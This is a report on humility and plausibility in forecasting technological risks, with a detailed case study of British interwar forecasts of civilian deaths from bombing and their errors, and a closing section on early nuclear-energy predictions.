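# Humility and plausibility in forecasting the risks of new technology

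## Possible, plausible and probable: three judgements about a future technology

Forecasting the risks of a new technology means judging, before the technology exists or has spread, what harm it could do and how likely that harm is. A health ministry preparing for the next epidemic could believe no account of it and buy no vaccine, or it could believe a vivid account of one virus, stock only a vaccine against that virus, and have nothing to offer when a different one arrives.

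Forecasters therefore face two competing demands. They should be humble, widening their range of expectations to reflect the known limits of their knowledge and the record of similar forecasts. They also need a believable account of what could happen, because nobody can prepare for an unspecified risk. This report sets aside dishonest forecasts by propagandists and salesmen, because a lie reveals little about judgement. The forecasters it considers were sincere and mostly well informed, so their errors came from how they reasoned from what they knew.

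Here, a forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date and preferably a probability, so that people can score it later. A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold, meant to help people prepare and not necessarily to describe the most likely course. Disputes over both often involve the words "possible", "plausible" and "probable", which people use almost interchangeably. Something is possible if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out (in a narrower sense, if human capability does not rule it out either). It is plausible if, given what people know of the world, it is credible enough to deserve serious attention; this judgement does not involve a number. It is probable if someone judges it likely, on a scale from 0 to 1 that obeys the rules of probability. A speaker can show that a danger is possible, then treat it as plausible and finally as likely, without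 arguing for either of the later claims.

### From possible to actual

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann orders "possible", "plausible", "probable" and a few other words so that each adds a condition to those before it. Most of the examples below are his.

| Rung | Condition it adds | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | No contradiction in thought | A circle with corners |
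| Physically possible | No conflict with the laws of nature | A perpetual motion machine |
| Technically possible | No conflict with planetary conditions or human capability | Time travel; a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan |
| Feasible | Does not defeat its own purpose, and fits the infrastructure, time, money, law and social attitudes of a given world | A tunnel under the Atlantic |
| Plausible | People can imagine it with some ease and would not be terribly surprised if it came about | Horse-drawn buses as public transport today |
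| Probable | Someone can put a number on it, and the number is high enough to count as likely | A harm too unlikely to call for measures |
| Actual | It is or was the case | Whatever never happens |

Solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, illustrates how these judgements differ. The idea is not self-contradictory, and no law of nature forbids it, since volcanic haze already has the same effect. It is technically possible if people can make the reflecting material and lift enough of it. To be feasible, it must also cool the planet without causing damage as bad as the warming, somebody must pay for it, and governments must tolerate it. These judgements all involve looking for contradictions, but to judge the technology plausible one has to tell an intelligible story in which somebody actually uses it. Nordmann observes that experts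 who assess the risks of solar radiation management have already judged it plausible, whether or not they admit it, because they would hardly study an option whose adoption would astonish them. They therefore owe an argument for that judgement. Assigning a probability requires experience of how often such things happen, which a good story does not provide.

The ladder ranks judgements, and events need not follow its order. Nordmann places on the top rung much that once looked improbable or even implausible, though nothing that was impossible. Something implausible can therefore still happen. Calling it implausible means only that people with the knowledge of the day saw no reason to spend time on it, and they may have been wrong.

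People also disagree about where a given technology stands. Nordmann considers the hydrogen economy technically possible but not feasible while making hydrogen takes more energy than the hydrogen gives back. Splitting water always involves such a loss, so by his wording hydrogen would never be feasible. An engineer who wants to store surplus wind power for the winter would answer that the loss does not defeat his purpose. Nordmann grants that feasibility is contentious in this way and insists only on the order of the judgements.

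Nordmann's treatment of very large harms is harder to accept. Risk analysts commonly multiply the probability of a harm by its size, so an unlikely catastrophe can count as much as a frequent nuisance. Nordmann does not judge plausibility this way. He considers the fear that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that swallows the earth. He argues that the size of the disaster does not make up for its low probability, and the claim remains implausible. This is a sensible guard against people who would win attention merely by describing a larger disaster. But it may also lead people to ignore a ruinous danger because nobody has explained in much detail how it could happen, and then nobody does the work that would show whether its probability really is low.

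### Plausibility squared

So far the question has been what is plausible in a given world, usually the present one. Forecasts about new technology mostly concern a different world, in which the technology exists and has changed things. The forecaster has to judge both whether that world could credibly follow from ours and what would be credible inside it. Nordmann calls this double judgement "plausibility squared".

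Either the condition or the consequence can be the implausible part of a claim about the future. If the police could read minds, it would be quite plausible that they arrested people before any crime took place, but the mind-reading itself is doubtful. A climate catastrophe is plausible enough, but Nordmann still finds it implausible that anyone would respond by hanging huge mirrors between the earth and the sun. Less exotic claims have the same structure. If someone says that cures for many genetic diseases are plausible once biologists can control the expression of RNA with atomic precision, the doubtful part is that biologists will gain such control, which a reader is apt to pass over because the word "once" presents it as a matter of time.

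Nordmann knows of no index that combines the two judgements. A forecaster who had numbers for both could multiply them. Suppose she gives a new technique a 20% chance of arriving and, if it does arrive, gives some consequence a 90% chance of following. The chance that the technique arrives and the consequence follows is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. A listener who takes in only the second judgement would think the chance was 90%.

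Another difficulty, which calculation can't address, is that the people who live in the future world will have different expectations and values from the people judging it now. Nordmann thinks that nobody can put himself in their position, and that refusing to try amounts to imposing present values on them.

He concludes that advisers should avoid plausibility squared where they can, and he offers two ways to do so. They can drop the word "future", treat the imagined world as an alternative to ours, and ask whether anyone should want it. Or they can restate the claim as a direct extension of research already under way. He expects many claims to fail when restated this way, and suspects that perhaps all of them should.

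Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, replies that Nordmann takes too narrow a view of what people do when they talk about the future. Nordmann treats anticipation as preparation based on knowledge of what may come. Urueña distinguishes predictivist, strategic, exploratory and critical-hermeneutic approaches. In the last, people examine and negotiate others' pictures of the future without claiming to know which is right. The reply is sound within its limits, and Nordmann himself sees value in studying why people find a given future credible. But it is less help to someone who must decide this year whether to pay for a precaution. Restating the claim as a present trend is a useful discipline for her when the danger grows out of work in progress, but it protects her poorly when the danger depends on a breakthrough. Nordmann's quarrel with speculative ethics, which arose over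 nanotechnology, concerns the same difficulty.

### A word without an agreed test

Scenario planners have relied on plausibility for decades, often because they distrust probabilities for distant events. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, reports that the literature treats plausibility as a necessary condition for a scenario but has no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of both words and found that rival schools had defined themselves by choosing one over the other. Ramírez and Selin want planners to combine the two in various ways instead.

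Proposed definitions of plausibility differ. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) requires enough evidence for a scenario to count as "occurrable", and lists indications for checking this. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) cites one definition on which a plausible scenario is consistent with what has happened before, and another that combines likelihood with a judgement of how good the supporting knowledge is. One reason for the disagreement is that planners use the word for two purposes, which Urueña distinguishes. They use it to rule out wild scenarios, and also to enable thought about futures they would otherwise ignore. A strict test helps with the first purpose but hinders the second, so planners with different priorities will not settle on the same test.

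Derbyshire and colleagues also tested whether the word "plausible" stretches people's thinking. They recruited 264 graduates online, showed them diagrams of the forces acting on British house prices and on deaths from Covid-19 in England, gave them a current figure for each, and asked for a high and a low value some months ahead. One group was asked for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and another for "surprising" ones. For house prices, the gap between high and low averaged £66,000 to £85,000 under "probable", £83,000 to £100,000 under "plausible" and £174,000 to £213,000 under "surprising", depending on how complicated the diagram was. The small difference between "probable" and "plausible" was just statistically significant for house prices and not significant for Covid deaths. "Surprising" widened the range in both. None of the participants were professional scenario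 planners, and the Covid result is less reliable because a few very large answers seem to have driven the average. Even so, the results suggest that asking for "plausible extremes" may do little to stretch people's thinking.

"Probable" is also easy to misread without a number. Hickman (2024), in *How Not To Predict The Future*, recalls that Sherman Kent of the CIA once asked 23 NATO analysts to convert phrases from intelligence reports into percentages. One analyst read "probable" as 30% and another as 80%.

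### Why a detailed story feels likelier

A believable account of the future needs some detail, but each added detail either lowers the probability of the whole account or leaves it unchanged. This follows from the conjunction rule. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which A happens.

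In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together, although the combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. Estimates about American oil consumption showed the same pattern, with 0.22% for a 30% fall in consumption and 0.36% for that fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. So did those of 245 students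 at the University of British Columbia, who gave 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people and 3.1% to such a flood following a Californian earthquake.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an entry on the discussion site GreaterWrong, points out that a group that never saw the invasion could not have read the question as "suspension but no invasion", the kind of misreading that critics of conjunction experiments often suggest. Forecasters who did see the invasion may have judged how likely a suspension would be if the Russians invaded, rather than how likely both events were. Tversky and Kahneman think that this conditional estimate probably pulled the answers upwards without anyone deliberately substituting it. They also concede that they built their problems to provoke the error, so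 the results do not show how common it is in ordinary forecasting.

The longer statement includes a reason, the invasion. A forecaster asked only whether the superpowers will break off relations has to think of a cause himself, and may not think of a good one. Another of their problems isolates this effect. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of various things the police might find. Among those whose list said only that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. Among those whose list added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. The motive made the killing easier to believe, even though it excluded cases in which he killed for revenge or in self-defence.

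Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining why it would happen. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. The effect was not uniform. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season raised their expectation that the team would get a major bowl invitation but did not change their predictions of its record. Carroll's explanation is that people judge likelihood partly by how easily an event comes to mind, and an event they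 have just imagined is easy to imagine again.

Scenario writers have to make a future imaginable so that people can prepare for it, but doing so also makes that future seem more likely to the writers and their audience.

The usual corrective is to multiply the probabilities of the steps. Suppose a disaster needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, so the whole sequence is unlikely. With ten such steps, the chance falls to about 11%. Asking for a number of people instead of a percentage also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was worded as "how many of the 100 participants",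 the share fell to 25%.

But the multiplication is only as good as the list of steps. Hickman, a professional forecaster, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI using two breakdowns that both seemed reasonable to her. The one with six steps gave 16.1%, and the one with four gave 1.7%. The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that the six-step version allows only one route to catastrophe, so blocking any step would prevent it. One could as easily list the things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman had noticed the general problem. People can easily picture a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps, but they underestimate the combined chance of the many unlikely ways it could fail. If five independent faults each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 41%.

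Adding up the probabilities of many unlikely events can also mislead. In September 2022 Hickman listed all the ways Xi Jinping might cease to be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party by the end of the year, gave each a small probability, and arrived at a 72% chance that he would stay. The crowd on the same forecasting platform gave 94%, and was right to be more confident. Hickman had not allowed for the fact that forecasters can easily keep inventing unlikely events and struggle to tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

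### The unfamiliar taken for the improbable

If people overestimate the likelihood of things they can easily picture, they should also underestimate the likelihood of things they struggle to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. They found that imagining a disease made it seem more likely when the image came easily and less likely when the image was hard to form. A committee that tries to picture a danger and fails can therefore become more complacent than it was before.

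The economist Thomas Schelling described the resulting error in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, a study of why the Japanese attack of 1941 surprised the United States. Military planners, he wrote, tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A contingency they have not thought through looks strange to them, so they assume it is improbable and see no need to think it through. This reasoning is circular, and the planners never look at evidence about the contingency itself.

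Schelling's remedy amounts to asking the question in a different order. He grants that an attack on Pearl Harbor was unlikely, but so was a Japanese war against the United States, and once one assumes that Japan had decided on war, the attack no longer looks reckless. By the conjunction rule, the planners sensed that war and the attack together were improbable, but they never examined the probability of the attack given war, which was not low. They also overlooked that the qualities that made the fleet a good deterrent made it an excellent target.

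The two errors have a common source and persist even when people try to avoid them. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often Americans die of various causes. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated some causes and underestimated others that were equally frequent. The researchers traced the errors to how much people had heard about a cause and how easily they could remember or imagine it. Telling participants to avoid these biases did not help.

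### Humility in both directions

People usually appeal to humility about the future to question someone else's forecast. Opponents of a precaution cite predicted disasters that never happened, while its supporters cite experts who wrongly said that nothing could go wrong. Humility favours neither side, because a reassurance is as much a forecast as an alarm is. Doubting an alarm lowers the estimate of harm and doubting a reassurance raises it, so where there is no reason to distrust one more than the other, doubt should widen the range of estimates at both ends.

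A wider range is not necessarily a better forecast, however. Tversky and Kahneman compare two predictions of inflation, one of 6% to 9% and one of 3% to 12%. The wider one is more likely to be correct, but the narrower one may be more useful to someone who has to set wages. A range wide enough to contain every outcome would not rule out any plan. The right width depends on the evidence, which comes mainly from the record of earlier cases.

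A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. In October 2004 the consultants Ove Arup and Partners Scotland reviewed the plan for a tram line in Edinburgh, then estimated to cost £320 million. They used the overruns of similar projects to calculate that the city needed £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line opened three years late and cost £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices, so the consultants were right to raise the estimate but raised it far too little.

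Tram lines resemble one another, but a new technology can be compared with very different sets of past cases, and the choice of reference class may settle the forecast before anyone has looked at the technology. Comparing it with all past inventions that alarmed people gives a low rate of disaster, while comparing it with all past weapons does not. A precedent can also stop being a good guide. Nordmann gives the case of a convicted offender who comes up for release after fifteen years of prison and psychological treatment. His record makes another offence plausible if he is the same man, but it is much weaker evidence if the treatment has changed him, and the number of his past offences cannot show whether it has.

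A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, since someone who gives every case the base rate may be perfectly calibrated without identifying which cases to worry about. Forecasters' calibration scores come mostly from questions that resolve within a few years.

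For warnings, the possible outcomes come to four.

| | Serious harm would have come without precautions | No serious harm would have come |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | Sound warning | False alarm |
| Nobody warned, or people dismissed the danger | Missed warning | Sound reassurance |

A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that would not have occurred even without precautions. A missed warning is a real danger that people dismissed, or did not look for, while there was time to act. The columns have to refer to what would have happened without precautions, because no disaster follows either a false alarm or a warning that leads to effective precautions. Telling these two apart requires a judgement about what would plausibly have happened if nobody had acted.

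A warning that proves to be a false alarm may still have been justified. If a well-calibrated forecaster warns of ten dangers and gives each a 10% chance, about nine of the warnings will be false alarms. Whether they were worth issuing depends on how burdensome the precautions were and how bad the tenth case was.

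## British forecasts of death from the air, 1918–1945

Between the two world wars, British officials tried to estimate how many civilians would die if an enemy bombed their cities. They had only a few raids to reason from, and they had to order hospital beds and coffins in advance. In *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), an official history of the wartime social services, Richard Titmuss used government files to reconstruct their reasoning in enough detail to show where it went wrong.

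### A multiplier from sixteen nights

Titmuss begins the chapter *The Expected Attack* with the First World War, when German raiders dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the British Isles. The raids caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton, including 1,413 deaths. In crowded London, the rate was 121 per ton for two daylight raids and 52 for sixteen night raids. In 1924 the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force, settled on an estimate of 50 casualties per ton for densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

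The evidence for 50 casualties per ton was thin, though the figure looked moderate beside 121. In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss goes back to the raw figures for the sixteen nights. The Air Staff had divided 1,088 casualties (270 dead and 818 injured) by an estimated 21 tons of bombs. The official history of the air war put the weight at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the rate to about 45. Two raids accounted for over 40% of the casualties, and a single printing works for 123 of them. The total also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 killed or injured in a rush for a shelter. Excluding those 158 and using the larger tonnage gives a rate of 930 ÷ 24.5, or about 38. The assumed share of deaths was also too high, since only about a quarter of the casualties were deaths.

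Titmuss adds that no fixed rate of casualties per ton could have held for long under the attack the planners imagined, because each further ton would have fallen among fewer people as others died, went to hospital or left the city.

The people who produced the estimates knew how speculative they were, but those who used them treated them as settled, partly because a department such as the Ministry of Health was in no position to argue with the Air Staff about bombing. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments were still multiplying by the figure of fifty but no longer knew where it had come from.

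The Spanish Civil War gave British planners a chance to correct their estimate of casualties per ton of bombs. In March 1938, during the worst few days of a long bombing campaign, a few raids on Barcelona with 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. The Air Raid Precautions Department of the Home Office used these raids to raise its planning figure to 72 casualties per ton: 24 dead, 24 seriously injured and 24 slightly injured. About six months later, the Home Office received totals for almost the whole war, which showed 730 tons dropped on Barcelona and 17.2 casualties per ton. That rate turned out to be close to the one in British cities. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the officials who needed this figure ever saw it.

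### The knock-out blow

The expected weight of bombs rose much faster than the multiplier. In 1922 Lord Balfour, then presiding over the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main body for war planning, warned of 75 tons a day falling on London indefinitely. Bombers had dropped three tons in the worst raid of the previous war. By 1934 the Air Staff expected up to 150 tons a day, and in 1937, alarmed by the speed of German rearmament, it raised the figure to 644.

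To reach 644 tons, the Air Staff first assumed that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for bombs aimed at France, leaving 1,500 tons, and then made further deductions for British defences, counter-attacks, bad weather and accidents. It also allowed for up to 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

These figures gave official backing to what contemporaries called the "knock-out blow". As the historian Brett Holman describes the theory in Airminded's *Facing Armageddon*, a huge fleet of bombers would attack London at the start of a war, perhaps before it was declared. High explosive, fire and gas would cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within hours or days, wreck essential services and set off a panic. The government would have to surrender within days or weeks. Novelists took up the experts' speculations, and their stories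 in turn influenced public debate.

The theory had a respectable technical argument behind it. Observers could usually detect bombers only when they crossed the coast, about fifty miles from London. The flight from the coast to the capital took about half an hour in the First World War, but faster aircraft had cut this to about ten minutes by the Second. In the 1930s a defending fighter that took off on the first alarm had only five to ten minutes to spare after climbing to the bombers' height. Stanley Baldwin was therefore describing a real weakness when he told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Radar removed much of this weakness in 1939 by detecting aircraft up to 120 miles out to sea, which gave the fighters 30 to 40 minutes' warning.

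### Rebuilding the 1937 estimate

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence considered how to compensate civilians for death and injury from bombing. It assumed an attack lasting sixty days, with 600,000 people killed and 1,200,000 injured. The implied weight of bombs can be recovered by working backwards:

1,800,000 casualties ÷ 60 days ÷ 50 casualties per ton = 600 tons a day

This is close to the Air Staff's 644 tons, which would have given 1.93 million casualties. The estimate was therefore the product of three inputs, and each can be replaced in turn with a value closer to what happened.

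| Input changed | Value in the estimate | Value nearer the record | Casualties in the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1,800,000 |
| Tons a day | 600 | 250 | 750,000 |
| Casualties per ton, in large cities | 50 | 17.5 | 630,000 |
| Casualties per ton, wherever bombs fell | 50 | 3.2 | 115,000 |
| Days of attack | 60 | 250 | 7,500,000 |

The daily weight comes from October 1940, when Germany was bombing London almost every night. In *The Night Offensive Against London*, a chapter of Collier's official history, British figures for that month average about 223 tons a day over the whole country, and German figures average about 265. The city casualty rate is the midpoint of the range of 15 to 20 per ton that Titmuss gives in *Arithmetic of Stress* for night raids on large cities. The rate of 3.2 is the total casualties of 1940 and 1941, about 183,500, divided by the total weight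 of bombs, about 57,000 tons. The main raids lasted from September 1940 to May 1941, roughly 250 days.

The committee overestimated the daily weight of bombs by a factor of about 2.4 and the casualty rate by much more. It applied a rate for crowded parts of London to every ton dropped, although many bombs fell on suburbs, docks and open country. It also underestimated how long the attack would last, but this did not offset the other errors. At 250 tons a day and 3.2 casualties per ton, sixty days of bombing would have caused 48,000 casualties, less than a thirtieth of the estimate.

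The same thing happens whenever someone multiplies uncertain quantities, because their errors multiply too. Three inputs that are each twice too high give an answer eight times too high. If the errors are independent, some inputs will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. But cautious planners tend to choose a high value for every input, so the final figure may be far more pessimistic than any of the assumptions behind it, as the conjunction rule implies.

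The raid of 15 October 1940 shows the error in the multiplier more directly. Over 400 bombers aimed nearly 540 tons of high explosive at Greater London, not far short of the daily weight in the estimate. At 50 casualties per ton, a third of them fatal, the multiplier predicted about 9,000 deaths. Collier records just over 400 deaths and nearly 900 serious injuries. The planners were more accurate about transport than about deaths, since the raid stopped trains at five main stations and burst a sewer into a railway tunnel.

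### What the bombing did over the whole war

Enemy action killed about 60,600 civilians in the United Kingdom between 1939 and 1945, according to the Ministry of Home Security figures in *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*. About 86,000 were seriously injured and 150,000 slightly injured. The deaths were a tenth of the 1937 estimate and were spread over more than five years.

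Germany dropped about twice the weight of bombs implied by the estimate but killed a tenth as many people as forecast. Six hundred tons a day for sixty days is 36,000 tons, and *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* puts the wartime total at about 71,000.

These tonnages are uncertain. British officials often had to estimate them from the number of aircraft and an assumed load for each, and German claims for seven heavy raids were 2.7 times as high as the British figures. For London, British estimates give 8,200 tons in 1940 and 1941, while *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities*, compiled from German sources, gives 18,800 tons for major night raids alone. Some of those bombs must have missed the city. If the German figures are more accurate, the planners' error about the weight of attack was smaller than the British figures suggest, and their error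 about casualties per ton was even larger. Their overall error hardly changes, because officials counted the dead far more reliably than the bombs.

Later official estimates were even higher. In Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008), Holman combined the figures current in about 1938, which were 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, 700 tons a day after that, and 48 people killed or seriously injured per ton. At those rates, a war beginning on 3 September 1939 would have killed or seriously injured 168,000 people on its first day and over two million in two months. The actual bombing killed or seriously injured a little over 16,000 people in its worst month, September 1940.

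### How much the precautions explain

Titmuss accepts that precautions explain part of the gap between forecast and outcome. He also blames uncritical use of the 1917–18 evidence, a lack of research on high explosive, and a general overestimate of German air power.

Some of the usual explanations account for very little of the gap between forecast and actual casualties. The absence of gas attacks accounts for none of it, because the estimates covered only high explosive. Planners expected gas to make up a quarter of the bomb load, but any deaths from it would have been added to the 600,000. The German switch to night bombing reduced casualties, since daylight raids caused about 50% more per ton, but it explains little of the gap because the planners had taken their multiplier from night raids.

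Evacuation and shelter mattered more. In London in early 1941, the casualty rate ranged from 2.9 per ton of bombs in areas with fewer than five people per acre to about 20 where there were more than forty. Moving people even a few miles from the centre therefore protected them. Children under fifteen entered hospital with air-raid injuries at less than half the rate of women aged 15 to 64, which Titmuss attributes to evacuation. Shelters in homes and gardens also spread people out at night, so one bomb was less likely to hit many of them.

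For a rough upper limit, suppose that shelter and evacuation accounted for the whole difference between 50 casualties per ton and 17.5. Without them, deaths over the war would have been nearly three times as high, at about 173,000. Even at that rate, Germany would have had to drop about three and a half times the weight of bombs that the British recorded to kill 600,000 people. The true effect was probably smaller, because Barcelona had suffered 17.2 casualties per ton without British precautions, although its people no doubt took shelter too.

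The effect of air defence is harder to assess. Losses to fighters forced most German bombers to attack at night, and nobody knows how much they would have dropped if they could have kept attacking by day. Holman argues that Britain had radar in time because people had worried about the bomber and looked hard for a way to stop it. If so, the fear helped to produce the defences that made the forecast look less accurate. The German force was also smaller than expected. In September 1940 it had just over 700 serviceable bombers in France and the Low Countries, far fewer than the 1,710 that the Air Staff had credited to Germany for April 1939. On an average night about 160 of them attacked London.

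The forecasters were right to warn of serious harm, and this was not a false alarm in the sense used here, because bombing killed tens of thousands of people despite the precautions. But they badly misjudged how great the harm would be and how quickly it would come.

### Empty beds and missing homes

Planners used the multiplier to decide what to buy. The Ministry of Health calculated that it needed between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients would stay, but adopted a target of 300,000. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. Spending on air raid precautions rose from £9.5 million in 1937–38 to £51 million in 1939–40, according to The National Archives' *Extract from War Cabinet Minutes concerning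 civil defence, November 1939*.

The planners had expected over 400,000 air-raid casualties to be in hospital after four weeks of bombing. Titmuss's *Hospitals in Demand* reports that the number never rose above 7,380 in September 1940. Through the following winter at least 70,000 casualty beds stood empty. Some reserve was sensible, because nobody knew which city Germany would bomb next and a spare bed in Devon could not be used for casualties in Coventry. But the size of the reserve harmed sick civilians. Hospitals had sent patients home at the outbreak of war, some of them untreated, as a reviewer in The Spectator (1950) recalled. By December 1940 waiting lists had become dangerously long. The government paid hospitals to keep casualty beds free, but the hospitals bore most of the cost of treating the sick. Charitable hospitals therefore had a reason to leave beds empty while London's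 public hospitals overflowed.

The planners were also slow to see that bombing would make far more people homeless than it killed. It drove about 35 people from their homes for every civilian killed, and by June 1941 some 2,250,000 had been made homeless at least for a time. A pre-war committee had forecast that at least 500,000 houses would be destroyed or damaged beyond repair in the first year. That was too high, since the total had reached only about 175,000 by May 1944. But Titmuss concludes that officials underestimated the damage done by each ton of bombs. They also gave little thought to where the occupants of damaged houses would go, because they were preoccupied with death and panic.

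In June 1940, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, two scientists at the Ministry of Home Security, used new data on the effects of bombs to make a better-informed forecast of what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. After the great raid that November, a government publication claimed that their figures for damage and casualties had been exactly right. Titmuss points out that, by British estimates, only 330 bombers had come, with half the number of bombs assumed. If the predicted damage did match the actual damage, the method must have underestimated what each bomb would do. Bernal and Garwood also had not considered homelessness.

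### The panic that did not come

Officials expected bombing to cause panic and mental breakdown as well as deaths. In 1924 a government committee predicted that bombing would affect morale "out of all proportion" to the physical damage. Planners first thought of evacuation in 1931 as a way to prevent a disorderly flight from London, and suggested a police cordon around the city. In 1937–38 the police asked for 17,000 regular troops to control the crowds. A group of eminent psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health in 1938 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant three to four million cases in six months.

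Titmuss searched thousands of official papers and found hardly any evidence behind this fear. The planners had noted that up to 300,000 Londoners sheltered in underground stations on one night in February 1918, and took this as a sign of panic. Sheltering there could as easily have been sensible, since the authorities had offered little other protection. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry that the bombing there had brought no marked rise in acute mental illness. His account did not support the psychiatrists' forecast, and they had no comparable record to counter it.

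Mass panic did not follow in Britain. Historians still disagree about quieter forms of distress, partly because few later writers challenged Titmuss's account of a resilient public, as Croft (2016) observes in *Rethinking civilian neuroses in the Second World War*. Critics of the official histories argue that many cases went unreported or that doctors treated them as physical illness. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, a re-examination of the medical evidence, found little sign that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but left open how many people developed physical symptoms from strain. This uncertainty about the amount of hidden suffering does not support the forecast of millions of breakdowns.

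### The forecast and appeasement

Historians disagree about how far fear of bombing explains appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Hitler that culminated in the Munich agreement of September 1938. Uri Bialer, in *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980), argues that this fear strongly influenced British policy during the 1930s. R. A. C. Parker, in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993), puts more weight on the convictions of the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, who Parker thinks rejected workable alternatives.

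Two politicians of the period left good testimony that the fear was real. Winston Churchill wrote afterwards that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. Harold Macmillan, then a backbencher and later prime minister, compared the expectation of air war in 1938 with the fear of nuclear war in the 1960s. Churchill shared much of the expectation but used it to argue for rearmament. He told Parliament in 1934 that bombing would drive three or four million people out of London, and he later opposed the Munich agreement. The forecast made war look more terrible, which must have helped those who wanted a settlement, but it did not by itself determine whether Britain should make concessions or arm.

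### Whether the fear was only early

Defenders of the pre-war forecasters can point to later bombing raids. By common estimates, Allied raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed about 37,000 people. In March 1945 American aircraft dropped roughly 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 80,000 to 100,000. That is about fifty deaths per ton, three times the rate the British planners had assumed. In August a single atomic bomb, a weapon first built that summer, killed at least 70,000 people in Hiroshima.

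These cases support the belief that aircraft could kill civilians on an enormous scale. They give much weaker support to the forecast that Britain used, which concerned German bombers, high explosive and the first weeks of a war that officials expected by 1939. Fire caused most of the deaths in Hamburg and Tokyo. In 1934 Churchill had called incendiaries the most dangerous form of air attack, but the official casualty estimates left them out. Mass death also did not reliably produce the predicted surrender. Germany fought on for almost two years after Hamburg, and Japan for five months after the Tokyo raid. Japan did surrender within days of the atomic bombings, but the Soviet Union had declared war on it in the same week, and historians dispute whether the bombings or the declaration mattered more.

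A forecast that came true in Japan in 1945, with different weapons, was still a poor guide to how many beds a British hospital planner would need in 1939. But anyone who concluded from London's survival in 1941 that cities could always withstand bombing would have been just as wrong about Tokyo.

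## Nuclear energy, 1933–1946: dismissals, a feared German bomb and a calculated catastrophe

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima depended on a nuclear chain reaction, which leading physicists had dismissed a few years earlier. Writers on expert judgement still cite those dismissals as a warning. Physicists of the same generation also feared that Germany would build the first atomic bomb and that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, but neither happened.

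### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. Physicists could by then turn one element into another by firing particles at it, and some people hoped to draw power from the process. Rutherford called such hopes "the merest moonshine", according to the summary in *Nature*. In a fuller statement given in a biography of him, he said that physicists could not control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent, and that he believed they probably never would. He was right about what physicists could do at the time, because most of the particles missed the nuclei and the process used far more energy than it released. But his prediction also covered methods that nobody had thought of yet.

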